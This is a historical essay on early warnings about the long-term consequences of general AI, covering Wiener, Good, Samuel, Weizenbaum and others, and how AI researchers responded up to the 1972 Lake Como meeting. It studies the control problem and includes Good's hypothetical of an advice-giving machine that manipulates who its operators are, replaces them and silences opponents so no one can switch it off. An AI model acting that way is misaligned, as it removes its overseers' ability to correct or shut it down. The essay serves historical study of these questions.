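# Early calls for AI researchers to study long-term consequences, and why technical research was slow to respond

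## What researchers were asked to do, and how a slow response can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in the 1950s. Within a few years, some AI researchers and a few outsiders were arguing that people should study the long-term consequences of general AI while engineers were still working out how to build it. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote the best-known of these early warnings. For decades, researchers responded mostly with rebuttals, occasional meetings and forecasts, and very few did technical work on the problem. People still disagree about how slow that response was. They also disagree about whether waiting was a mistake, because researchers may not have known how to do the work any earlier.

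### The main terms

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. A program that could learn chess, keep a company's accounts and draft a physics paper would qualify, but one that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. Older texts use the term "machine intelligence" or, for a machine far more intelligent than any human, "ultraintelligent machine".

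Near-term consequences come from systems that already exist or soon will, as when a bank's software unfairly turns down loan applicants. Long-term consequences are the effects people expect from AI much more capable than the systems of the day, such as operators losing the ability to correct or stop a machine. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that writers who use these labels conflate four things: how advanced the system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. These don't always go together, since an algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality for generations. The early warnings were about how advanced the machine would be, so research in 1975 on the privacy of computer records may have been useful, but it doesn't count as a response to Good.

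The intelligence explosion is Good's hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would cause a rapid rise in machine intelligence. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Good's example from a 1959 report. In the example, someone spends perhaps $100 million to build a machine that is good enough to work on designing an even better one. From then on, people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

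The control problem is how people can keep a machine more capable than themselves doing what they want. Suppose a company gives control of its finances to a system that understands them better than any of its accountants. The reports look fine, but nobody on the staff can check them. If the system's goal differs slightly from what the company meant, the staff may not find out until the money is gone.

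Technical safety research means stating a worry of this sort as a mathematical or engineering problem and trying to solve it. One such worry is that a machine would stop its operators from switching it off. A researcher can model a machine, an operator and an off switch, and work out under what conditions a machine that always picks the best action for its goal will leave the switch alone. An essay urging operators to keep control of the switch may give sensible advice, but it is not technical safety research. Alignment is the part of this research aimed at making a system's goals match those of its makers or users.

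### The field from 1955 to 2026

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They proposed to work from the conjecture that a person could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, mentions an earlier starting date for the field, which goes back to a paper Alan Turing wrote in 1947. The Dartmouth proposal lists seven research topics, including self-improvement by machines but not the consequences of success. This omission shows little, because scientists seeking funding for a summer's work have little reason to dwell on what might go wrong decades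 later.

Symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules its programmers wrote, became the dominant approach. By the early 1970s it had fallen well short of its promises, and in Britain the Lighthill report of 1973 criticized the field's ambitions. Popular histories describe a first "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980, meaning a period when funding falls after the field fails to deliver. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) disputes this with membership figures. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories, whose researchers later wrote the field's memoirs, may well have run short of money while the field as a whole was growing quickly.

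The AI boom of the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers gathered by interviewing human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders. It had 480 rules at its first release, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that expectations were too high and described a possible collapse that some colleagues were already calling the "AI winter". The collapse came by the end of the decade. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, treats this as the real winter and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

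The recovery came from deep learning, an approach that the textbooks had dismissed. It uses large networks of simulated neurons, which learn from data instead of following written rules. People usually date its breakthrough to 2012, when such a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By October 2026, companies were selling single models that could converse, write software and work through advanced mathematics, and people were seriously debating whether these models already counted as "general AI".

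### How soon early researchers expected general AI

Early forecasts of general AI are directly relevant to whether researchers responded too slowly. A researcher who expects general AI in twenty years, and thinks the control problem might take that long to solve, has a reason to start at once, while one who expects it in two centuries can reasonably leave the problem to someone else.

Muehlhauser, who was then advising the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI risk, read several histories of the field and many of the original predictions in context. He puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". Marvin Minsky, who built up MIT's AI laboratory, thought in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our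 lifetime", and in 1967 he expected the problem of AI to be solved within a generation. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the most famous quotations are taken out of context or disputed. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but the surrounding passage is about the division of labour, and in it he expects people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky the even bolder claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied having said it. His denial is easy to believe, because the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving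 it as "Ronald".

There were also sceptics from the start. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, considered what people would do if machines got smarter and started to take over. He said that problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky's optimistic wagers at a 1961 panel discussion and asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled.

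The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered, 27% expected machines at the level of an adult human within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later (figures are rounded). After about 1973, though, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser examined a collection of predictions that includes only three published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from growing computer power.

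The complaint that "they said it was coming and didn't prepare" is therefore fair against Simon and Minsky but weak against Shannon. It is weaker still against someone who entered the field in 1980, when older colleagues were warning against this kind of forecast. Nobody knows how typical Simon and Minsky were because, as Muehlhauser points out, the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how fast the field would move.

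### Four things a field can do with a warning

Researchers can respond to a warning by publishing a reply, holding a meeting, funding a study, or doing technical research. People who disagree about how slowly AI researchers responded are often counting different kinds of response.

One episode shows how much the measured delay depends on what counts as a response. In June 1972 Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, met nine other men at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of their work. Most of them belonged to what the sociologist James Fleck later named the "AI establishment", the closely connected researchers who led the field in its first decades. Powell (2023) reconstructed the episode from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, but found little support in the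 group. He also tried and failed to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976. The group proposed technical research on "program-understanding-programs" as a remedy for loss of control, but took the proposal no further. Counting from Good's 1959 report, the field took thirteen years to hold a meeting, but that meeting would not count as a response if only technical research counted.

How to measure a slow response depends on what researchers were asked to do. For a published reply, the obvious measure is the number of years between the warning and the reply, though Shannon replied early and still put the question off. A meeting can be judged by how soon it was held and whether it led to anything, and a study by whether anyone paid for it and whether anyone finished it.

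Technical research is the hardest to measure, because a count of papers or people means little without the size of the field. The ten people at Lake Como equaled less than 1% of SIGART's 1,241 members the next year, though this compares only scale, since the ten may not all have been members. SIGART's membership nearly tripled in the following five years, so a steady number of people working on consequences would have been a shrinking share of the field.

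People also disagree about what the field was supposed to be doing. Powell faults the Lake Como group for focusing on machines of human-level intelligence and neglecting harms that would arrive sooner. A reader who shares Good's concerns would find the same meeting inadequate because none of the participants worked on human-level machines afterward. Both can call the response slow, but they would have wanted Michie to spend the £4,000 on different things.

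### When the research became possible

Suppose someone publishes a warning in year W, and the first real technical work on it appears in year R. It is tempting to call R − W the delay. But nobody could have done the work before some year P, when the necessary concepts or machines first existed. The delay that can fairly count against the field is

delay = R − max(W, P),

that is, the time from whichever came later, the warning or the possibility of acting on it.

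In an invented case, a warning comes in 1960 and the first result in 2010. The field wasted fifty years if the research was possible all along, but only five if it depended on techniques that arrived in 2005. The dates of warnings and first results are on record, but the date when the research became possible is not, and most of the argument about delay is about that date. Prunkl and Whittlestone similarly observe that in current disputes, much of the scepticism about research on advanced AI seems to come from doubt that anyone can work on it productively yet.

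P also differs between kinds of response. People can write replies and organise meetings without a working machine, so "too early" is a poor excuse for doing neither. It is a much better excuse for the absence of experiments, which need systems capable enough to show the behaviour in question. Mathematical work falls somewhere between. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues list self-improvement as a topic and add that it can probably "be studied abstractly as well". If that was right in 1955, some theory of self-improving machines was possible before the first warnings appeared, which makes a late P hard to defend for mathematical work.

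The best evidence on the other side is that AI methods changed. When an expert system made a mistake, an engineer could follow the chain of rules that led to it and correct the faulty one. Safety techniques that relied on this would have been little use for deep learning systems, which have no such list of rules to read. A 1983 AI textbook has only two sentences on learning in random networks, explaining why it doesn't cover them further. Powell notes that several harms the 1972 group predicted did occur, but through methods the group had never considered. Early engineering work might therefore have solved the wrong problem. The objection has less force against abstract theory, which need not assume any particular kind of program, but it is a reason not to count all fifty years of possible work as useful.

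### What each kind of evidence is good for

A published text shows that someone held a view by a certain date, or at least was willing to publish it. It is poor evidence of how many colleagues agreed, and the *Life* article shows the need to check who is quoting them.

Archives bring a historian closer to what people did. According to one published history, John McCarthy, the Dartmouth proposal's first author, refused to join the 1972 meeting, but Powell found from the Rockefeller Foundation's records that he was there. However, archives survive unevenly and take years to read. Michie's papers are at the British Library, where Valsala Narayanan was still working on them as a doctoral student in July 2026 (Narayanan, *Biology in machine intelligence*, 2026), so the account of his efforts may yet change.

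The 1972 survey shows how opinions about timing were spread across a group of 67 people, which a collection of quotations could not show. But it doesn't seem to have asked them how confident they were, and their opinions don't show what they did in response.

Counts are useful for checking memories, as the SIGART figures show, but they depend on who counted and where they looked. The collection of 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes 23 from one man's interview series and 18 from a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists. Contractors working with an organisation that grew out of that circle assembled the collection. A search that started from machine-learning conferences might have produced quite a different set.

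Interviews are the most direct way to learn a researcher's reasons, but people tend to remember their past opinions favorably. Minsky said in the 1990s that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's joke estimate that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. The earliest endorsement by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, so nobody can now tell whether Minsky remembered correctly.

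Only an experiment gives good evidence about causes. An investigator could require half of a group of scientists to write about the consequences of their projects, ask nothing of the other half, and see whose plans change. This would show whether present-day researchers respond when asked about consequences, but nobody can run the experiment on the researchers of 1960.

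## Published warnings and replies, 1951 to 1988

Much of the debate about intelligent machines between 1951 and 1988 took place in print, and the texts show what each writer feared and what, if anything, he wanted researchers to do about it. The proposals matter because it is hard to call researchers slow to do something nobody had proposed.

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest warnings in a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI by Luke Muehlhauser, writing under his online alias, quotes Turing's conclusion. Turing had described ways for machines to learn and improve, and he thought that once they began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. These lines are a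 forecast and give no advice to anyone building such a machine, so 1951 is a doubtful starting point for measuring the field's delay. The novelist Samuel Butler had urged people to destroy every machine in 1863, but that gave engineers little they could act on.

### Wiener's argument in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began by disputing what he considered a common belief, that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, which he thought learning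 machines had already disproved. People who hold this belief tend to conclude that they can always step in and change what a machine is doing.

His example was checkers, for which IBM had developed a strong program. The simplest kind of game-playing program judges a move by scoring the position it leads to, with fixed weights:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained or lost) + w₂ × (mobility of the pieces) + …

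The program plays whichever move scores highest. Because its weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can keep using that trick. A learning program occasionally stops to review its past games and works out which weights would have best fit the games it won. It then plays with the new weights, and the old trick may fail. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen every feature in the formula but could no longer foresee the program's moves.

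Wiener conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a fast machine might finish its task long before then, and they would understand it too late to prevent any harm. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who can't stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't find out in time that he should press it.

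Then there is the goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that someone has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, because the factory has filled up with bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Some invented numbers show how speed makes a badly stated goal more expensive. The unsold stock is

(bottles made per week − bottles sold per week) × weeks before anyone notices.

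If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a week and sells 6,000, a 26-week delay leaves 104,000 unsold. If it makes 20,000 a week, with the same sales and the same delay, 364,000 go unsold, three and a half times as many.

Wiener applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. Programmers would have to train a learning machine on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may arrive at a policy that wins under those rules but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

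The article is less careful when it compares machines to slaves. Wiener argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two don't go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up running their Roman owners' affairs. He thought the takeover that Butler had predicted came nearer as machines improved. Unlike the bottle factory example, this comparison involves a servant with purposes of its own, and it was the easiest part for critics to attack.

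Wiener was more definite about what he feared than about what he wanted researchers to do. He wrote that people who start a fast machine they can't interrupt had better be "quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire, and that their understanding of machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. Meeting these standards would require research into ways to check a stated goal against the real one, and ways to explain a learned strategy quickly enough to act on it. Wiener didn't propose either project. He closed by asking scientists in general to use their imagination and examine where their new powers might lead. Others put his worry into mathematical form only decades later.

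### Samuel's reply, and what it left out

On 16 September 1960, *Science* published a reply by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program. In its best-known passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said that any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from those by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

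This is a fair answer to the slave comparison. A program that adjusts its weights has no wish to be free of its programmer, and Wiener had not explained how it would acquire one. On checkers, the two men agreed about the facts but described them differently. Samuel had supplied the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, and the program had set the weights by playing games. One can say that he "put in" the result, since it follows from his instructions, but that wouldn't have helped him predict the program's next move, which was what Wiener cared about.

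Samuel's reply does not answer the bottle factory example. Even if everything he said is true of the factory, the owner still goes bankrupt. The factory would have no will, and its only intention would be exactly the one its owner specified, which is to make as many bottles as possible. Running the line all night and ordering more glass would be subsidiary intentions, derived from that one by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions helps explain the bankruptcy, because a person can read over the goal he has stated but will rarely work through everything that follows from it.

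Wiener's later remarks confirm that his warning didn't depend on the machine having a will. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that if people let themselves become less smart than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He compared the automaton to magic in the old stories, which may give people what they ask for but won't tell them what to ask for. Some people wanted systems that would tell them when to push the nuclear button. Wiener preferred systems that would show what would happen if somebody pushed it under many different circumstances, and when not to push it. This is closer to a research proposal than anything in his 1960 article.

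The same magazine asked Robert Fano, who directed a large MIT project on shared computers, whether anyone should halt computer technology. He thought that was impossible, like preventing a river from flowing to the sea, and said people should build dams and waterworks to control the flow. But he also compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. The knife comparison makes safety depend on the user's behavior rather than on someone designing controls.

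Samuel (1962) kept to his position in *Artificial Intelligence*, telling the readers of a social-science journal that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964) reported more of Samuel's reasons in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for *Fortune*. Samuel expected people to write programs that would modify their own rules, and programs that would instruct one machine to design and construct a more powerful one, so he accepted much of what Good had predicted. But he insisted that no machine could do any of this until a person had shown it how, and that this would require the person to understand more than before, so human understanding would always stay ahead.

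Samuel's whole argument depends on that premise, and his contemporaries had reason to doubt it. I. J. Good had questioned it in a December 1958 lecture at a laboratory of IBM, Samuel's own company. In the published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) granted that it seems hopeless to imitate intelligence without knowing exactly what intelligence is, but pointed out that this isn't logically certain, because someone might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. He was discussing the Perceptron, a design by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that used randomly connected artificial neurons. Rosenblatt wanted it to distinguish classes of things without precise programming, and without its designers first understanding what the classes were.

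According to Burck, Samuel acknowledged that a machine as complex as the brain might be an exception and act independently of people. But nobody knew enough about the brain's wiring to build a reasonable copy, and he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents per cell and one cent per connection. This doesn't fit the rest of his article, where he gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10 billion at those prices. Reaching $1 quintillion would require connecting every cell to every other cell.

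Samuel was right that nobody in 1964 knew how to wire such a machine, but wrong to think that builders would need that knowledge before they could get far. The networks behind deep learning are not copies of the brain, but engineers built them without being able to explain most of what the networks learn. This undercuts Samuel's main reason for dismissing the danger, though it doesn't prove that Wiener was right about it.

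Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind two decades later, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani his comments on one of Wiener's older papers. In his drafts he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified. He preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had written that the dangers of the machine come from human stupidity and not from any independent will. But Wiener said much the same in the 1964 interview. The two men disagreed less about the source of the danger than about whether it deserved attention. The absence of an accidental nuclear war by 1981 was some evidence about the systems of the day, but not about machines more capable than people, which did not yet exist.

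### A field that felt it needed defending

Other AI researchers' writing from the time helps explain Samuel's impatience. On 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply appeared, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, issued "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", a paper he wrote to improve the climate for AI research. The bookseller's blog Ptak (2011) reproduces a bibliography that gives this date and also lists a 1963 printing in *Datamation*, a computing magazine, so Armer evidently thought the case still needed making three years later. Burck noted that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought trying to imitate the brain was sacrilegious.

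Some critics of these researchers held that machines could never think, and others that thinking machines would be dangerous. "Neither a myth nor a threat" was a reply to both. The researchers were still trying to win over the public, which is a plausible motive for playing down Wiener's warning. Whatever the motive, some of Samuel's arguments were sound.

### Good's request for an association

Good's lecture is mostly about brains and perceptrons, but it also contains the first version of his argument about an explosion of machine intelligence, a name he gave it in 1965. His definition of learning helps explain the idea. An organization with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it is learning if it improves the procedure from experience. The method it uses to improve the procedure is itself a procedure, of "type II", which the organization can also learn to improve, and so on. Wiener described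 similar levels in game-playing machines, where each level revises the policy of the one below.

lukeprog quotes the passage in which Good concludes that an explosion will "clearly" occur once a machine is good enough to design a better one. It is less clear than that. Suppose each machine adds half as much improvement as the machine before it. A first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 5, then 2.5, and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good's conclusion needs the second case, and in this passage he gives no reason to expect it.

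He was more cautious about the outcome. It might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. His definition of learning doesn't help with this, because it describes how an organization that already has an aim gets better at pursuing it. Giving a machine the right aim is a separate problem, the same one Wiener illustrated with bottles.

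In a 1970 essay on the social repercussions of computers, Good called for an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980. He argued that even if the machine had only a small chance of arriving soon, its consequences for good or ill would be so large that it wasn't too early to think about them.

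In the same essay he considered the suggestion that people could simply be ready to switch off the machine's power. He imagined an advice-giving machine that recommends who should be appointed as its operators, suggests paying them well, and picks older men who don't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces the operators with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good was partly joking, but the story contains an argument. An employer might well accept each of the early recommendations because it sounds reasonable, and by the end nobody who would use the switch can reach it.

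Wiener had said the switch might fail for a different reason, because the operator might not learn in time that he should use it. Better instruments would help with that, but much less in Good's scenario, where the machine has influenced who is chosen to read them. For that reason Good told his readers to watch the machine's "motivation", as they would a politician's. He assumed, without explaining why, that the machine would have some reason to stay switched on. His scenario also depends on people taking the machine's advice without checking who benefits.

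An association doesn't need a working machine, so it wasn't too early to start one. Donald Michie's meeting at Lake Como two years later covered some of the same subjects but didn't lead to a permanent body. Some writers after Good gave reasons why an association might have been pointless. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz agreed that an ultraintelligent machine might take over, or that human survival might depend on building one early, but he doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict its effects. If he was right, an association could have met every year without learning what those effects would be. His objection is stronger against forecasts than against safeguards, since people can install a fuse without knowing which appliance will fail.

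Others accepted the danger and argued that people would go ahead regardless. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that a government that restricts the information it gives to a superhuman machine will get poor advice, while one that doesn't has in effect surrendered the country to the machine's judgment. Cade added that any nation that refuses to surrender control in this way will fall behind one that accepts. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he argued for building them quickly. He reasoned that a deadly virus or an asteroid will come along sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable civilization has a better chance of surviving it. He may well have been right about that, but it is no reason to neglect safeguards while building such a civilization.

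In 1970 Good wanted safeguards discussed well before the ultraintelligent machine arrived. By 1982 he was less sure about that order. He observed that philosophers had failed to settle the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, so people couldn't rule out building the machine first and then asking it for the answers. That approach works only if people can trust the machine's answers before they have settled what its aims should be.

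### Weizenbaum, Nilsson and the turn to nearer consequences

From the mid-1970s, AI researchers argued most over warnings about other things. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that researchers should avoid some applications, or approach them only with the greatest caution. Rosenberg (1988) quotes two of his examples in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. Weizenbaum called a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer "obscene". He also objected to speech recognition, on which the US Department of Defense was spending heavily. He suggested that many governments did little telephone tapping perhaps only because a person had to listen to every call. A machine that understood speech could discard the uninteresting calls and transcribe the rest.

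This request was much clearer than Wiener's, and researchers could have complied at once by turning down certain projects. John McCarthy, Benjamin Kuipers and Donald Michie all reviewed the book, and McCarthy called it moralistic and incoherent in his review, "An Unreasonable Book". Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalled that the AI community met the remarks on speech recognition "with derision and charges of paranoia". He gave no source and was writing twelve years later, but Samuel's drafts on Wiener contain a similar charge. Weizenbaum was right about the technology, at least, since software that transcribes phone calls cheaply is now common.

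Weizenbaum's book and its reception show that AI researchers would argue about ethics in public when somebody criticized work they were already doing. The debate wasn't about the control problem, since telephone surveillance doesn't require a machine more capable than a human clerk. Weizenbaum also wanted people to refuse the work, whereas Good wanted them to prepare for its success.

In 1984, Nils Nilsson, a prominent AI researcher and senior scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California, published "Artificial Intelligence, Employment and Income" in *AI Magazine*. He had presented the subject at the main international AI conference the year before. He argued that AI would cause widespread unemployment and that this needn't be bad, as long as society found another way to distribute income. He also remarked in passing that many AI scientists believed machines would inevitably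 equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty".

Kornell, Park, Dungan, Schopman and Drager (1985), in *Letters to the Editor*, wrote mainly about things other than that sentence. Jim Kornell hoped that AI would bring medical expertise to countries such as Kenya, under local control. Christopher Dungan raised pollution and the exhaustion of minerals, and doubted that people would do much with their free time besides watching television. Joop Schopman, writing from Utrecht, thought that no country could prepare for mass unemployment by itself, and that the think tank Nilsson had suggested would have little influence. David Drager accused Nilsson of the sort of fantasy that researchers produce when they want funding, and asked how often factory workers had voted on whether to automate. Nilsson replied that workers should have a third choice besides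 losing their income to automation or keeping a dull job, which was to automate and use the gains to pay everyone an income.

Only Robert Park concentrated on the forecast itself. He had read it to some friends, who said that the researchers had been watching too much television, and he doubted that a machine would ever pick up a language just by listening, as every small child does. Schopman disagreed with the forecast too. Neither of them expected the machines, so the control problem didn't arise for them. Nilsson couldn't dismiss the problem that way, since he told Park he wouldn't want to bet on any barrier holding. Yet the only question he and the letter writers raised about machines that surpass people in every mental ability was how to divide up what the machines produce. Nobody asked whether such machines would keep doing what people wanted. Five letters that an editor chose to print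 are a small sample, but they came from readers interested enough in AI's social effects to write in.

Wiener had already written in the 1960s, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, that unemployment from automation was no longer a matter of conjecture. But for him it was one worry among several, while Nilsson and his correspondents treated it as the main consequence of success in AI.

Rosenberg was dissatisfied with Nilsson as well. He called Nilsson's vision almost purely utopian, and complained that nobody had explained how a capitalist society would come to share out the wealth that machines produced. His report of September 1988 asked for a "major programme of study" and called on AI researchers to speak openly about the implications of their work instead of leaving that to outsiders. Of all the texts from these decades, it has the most detailed list of things to investigate:

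- what AI could realistically do at the time and in the near future
- its effects on workplaces, such as monitoring and the loss of skills
- the burden on people who have to work around systems that are less intelligent than advertised
- its role in decisions, including military ones such as judging whether a nuclear attack is under way
- its use in surveillance
- the assumptions behind forecasts of a society without poverty

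Several of these overlap with Wiener's concerns. A few weeks before Rosenberg wrote, an American warship full of advanced electronics had shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, which is close to the kind of fast, badly informed decision Wiener had described. But machines that outgrow human control aren't on the list, and they come up only once, in a passage on science fiction. Rosenberg summarized stories, including Jack Williamson's novels, in which computers with the power to protect people from themselves interpret the mission so literally that human life loses all its challenge. He thought the stories raised "some interesting questions" and went on to missile defense. Wiener's central example in *Science* 28 years earlier had also been a machine that follows its instructions too literally.

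Williamson's stories about the humanoids may also have reached the AI establishment through Marvin Minsky. lukeprog lists Minsky's 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction story by Vernor Vinge, as further reading on the problem in the first humanoid story. Twenty years earlier, Burck had put Minsky among the optimists for believing that intelligent problem-solving machines would quite possibly dominate the coming era, a prospect Minsky looked forward to.

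### Who read the warnings

Some of these writers certainly read each other. Samuel read Wiener in 1960 and was still annoyed in 1981, and Rosenberg had read both Weizenbaum and Nilsson. There is little other evidence of such reading. Rosenberg's reference list has 28 entries, including three science-fiction novels, but nothing by Wiener, Good or Turing. When he called for a programme of study in 1988, he did not mention that Good had called for an association in 1970, and quite possibly did not know.

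lukeprog had research assistants and was looking specifically for early arguments that AI might be catastrophic. His timeline has eight entries for the years 1951 to 1988, three of which are about Good. Wiener's article isn't in it, though it had appeared in one of the most widely read scientific journals in the world. The timeline claims only to be incomplete, so this is no great fault, but it shows how easily even a well-placed warning could drop out of sight. Good's first version had a much smaller audience to begin with, since it came out as an IBM research report.

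People may have read a warning without citing it, or acted on it without publishing anything. Shortly before Burck's article appeared, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned in *Science* that military computers might soon react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to make a judgment. Burck considered their case one-sided, but he assured his readers that military and computer experts, whom he didn't name, were already studying the problem of speed. If those studies existed, they are more likely to be in military and contractor files than in any journal.

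## Two meetings of AI researchers, 1972 and 2009

In June 1972 Michie's group met at Lake Como to discuss what their work might do to society, and in February 2009 nineteen AI researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to discuss much the same question. Both times a prominent member of the field had put the question to his colleagues directly, so the records of these meetings are better evidence of what leading researchers thought than the few published replies to Wiener and Good.

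### Michie's plans for Lake Como

Donald Michie was a wartime codebreaker and then a geneticist before he took up machine intelligence at Edinburgh. In August 1970 he began writing to the Rockefeller Foundation to arrange a meeting. The foundation hosted it almost two years later, from 11 to 15 June 1972, at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre at Bellagio. Powell used the foundation's files and Michie's own papers to reconstruct how Michie's plans changed.

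In April 1971 Michie wanted to discuss threats, including unemployment, damage to people's opinion of their own intellect, and military dangers. His planned title referred to the "social responsibility" of people who worked on machine intelligence. By the following summer he had changed it to "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell interprets this as a move away from morality and toward predicting consequences, including good ones. The change in wording matters because the new title no longer implied that researchers had a duty to act.

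Another possible explanation is that Michie simply borrowed the phrase from "Social Implications of Intelligent Machines", a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped him found the Edinburgh department. Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject himself, so he used Gregory's paper to support his request for money.

Gregory argued that important effects of a technology often start where nobody is looking. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. He also thought that whether to have a machine act as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by adding up the good and bad results. The scientist Jacob Bronowski, whom the foundation consulted, wrote that a conference of the same standard deserved support. But Gregory had moved to Bristol by then, and he didn't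 go to Lake Como.

Michie's selection of papers for the group was narrower. It included an essay on the first ultraintelligent machine by Good, a close friend of his since their codebreaking days. Two technical papers in the selection don't mention social implications. The most critical item was a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained that the typical essay on computers trusted computer scientists to protect everybody else. Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article, although it was about the kind of machine the group was going to discuss.

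### Who came, and who didn't

The academics besides Michie were John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. (McCarthy had left MIT years earlier, though Powell places him there.) Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM, and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth man was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whose personal interest in the subject led Michie to invite him as a "lay assessor".

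Nearly everyone at Lake Como belonged to Fleck's AI establishment, though Michie thought the group was varied. It was varied in that several of the men had worked in industry or government, including Taylor, who had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency, whereas the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 had been much more academic. Michie also invited three other AI researchers who couldn't come, including Nils Nilsson, who later wrote about machines and unemployment.

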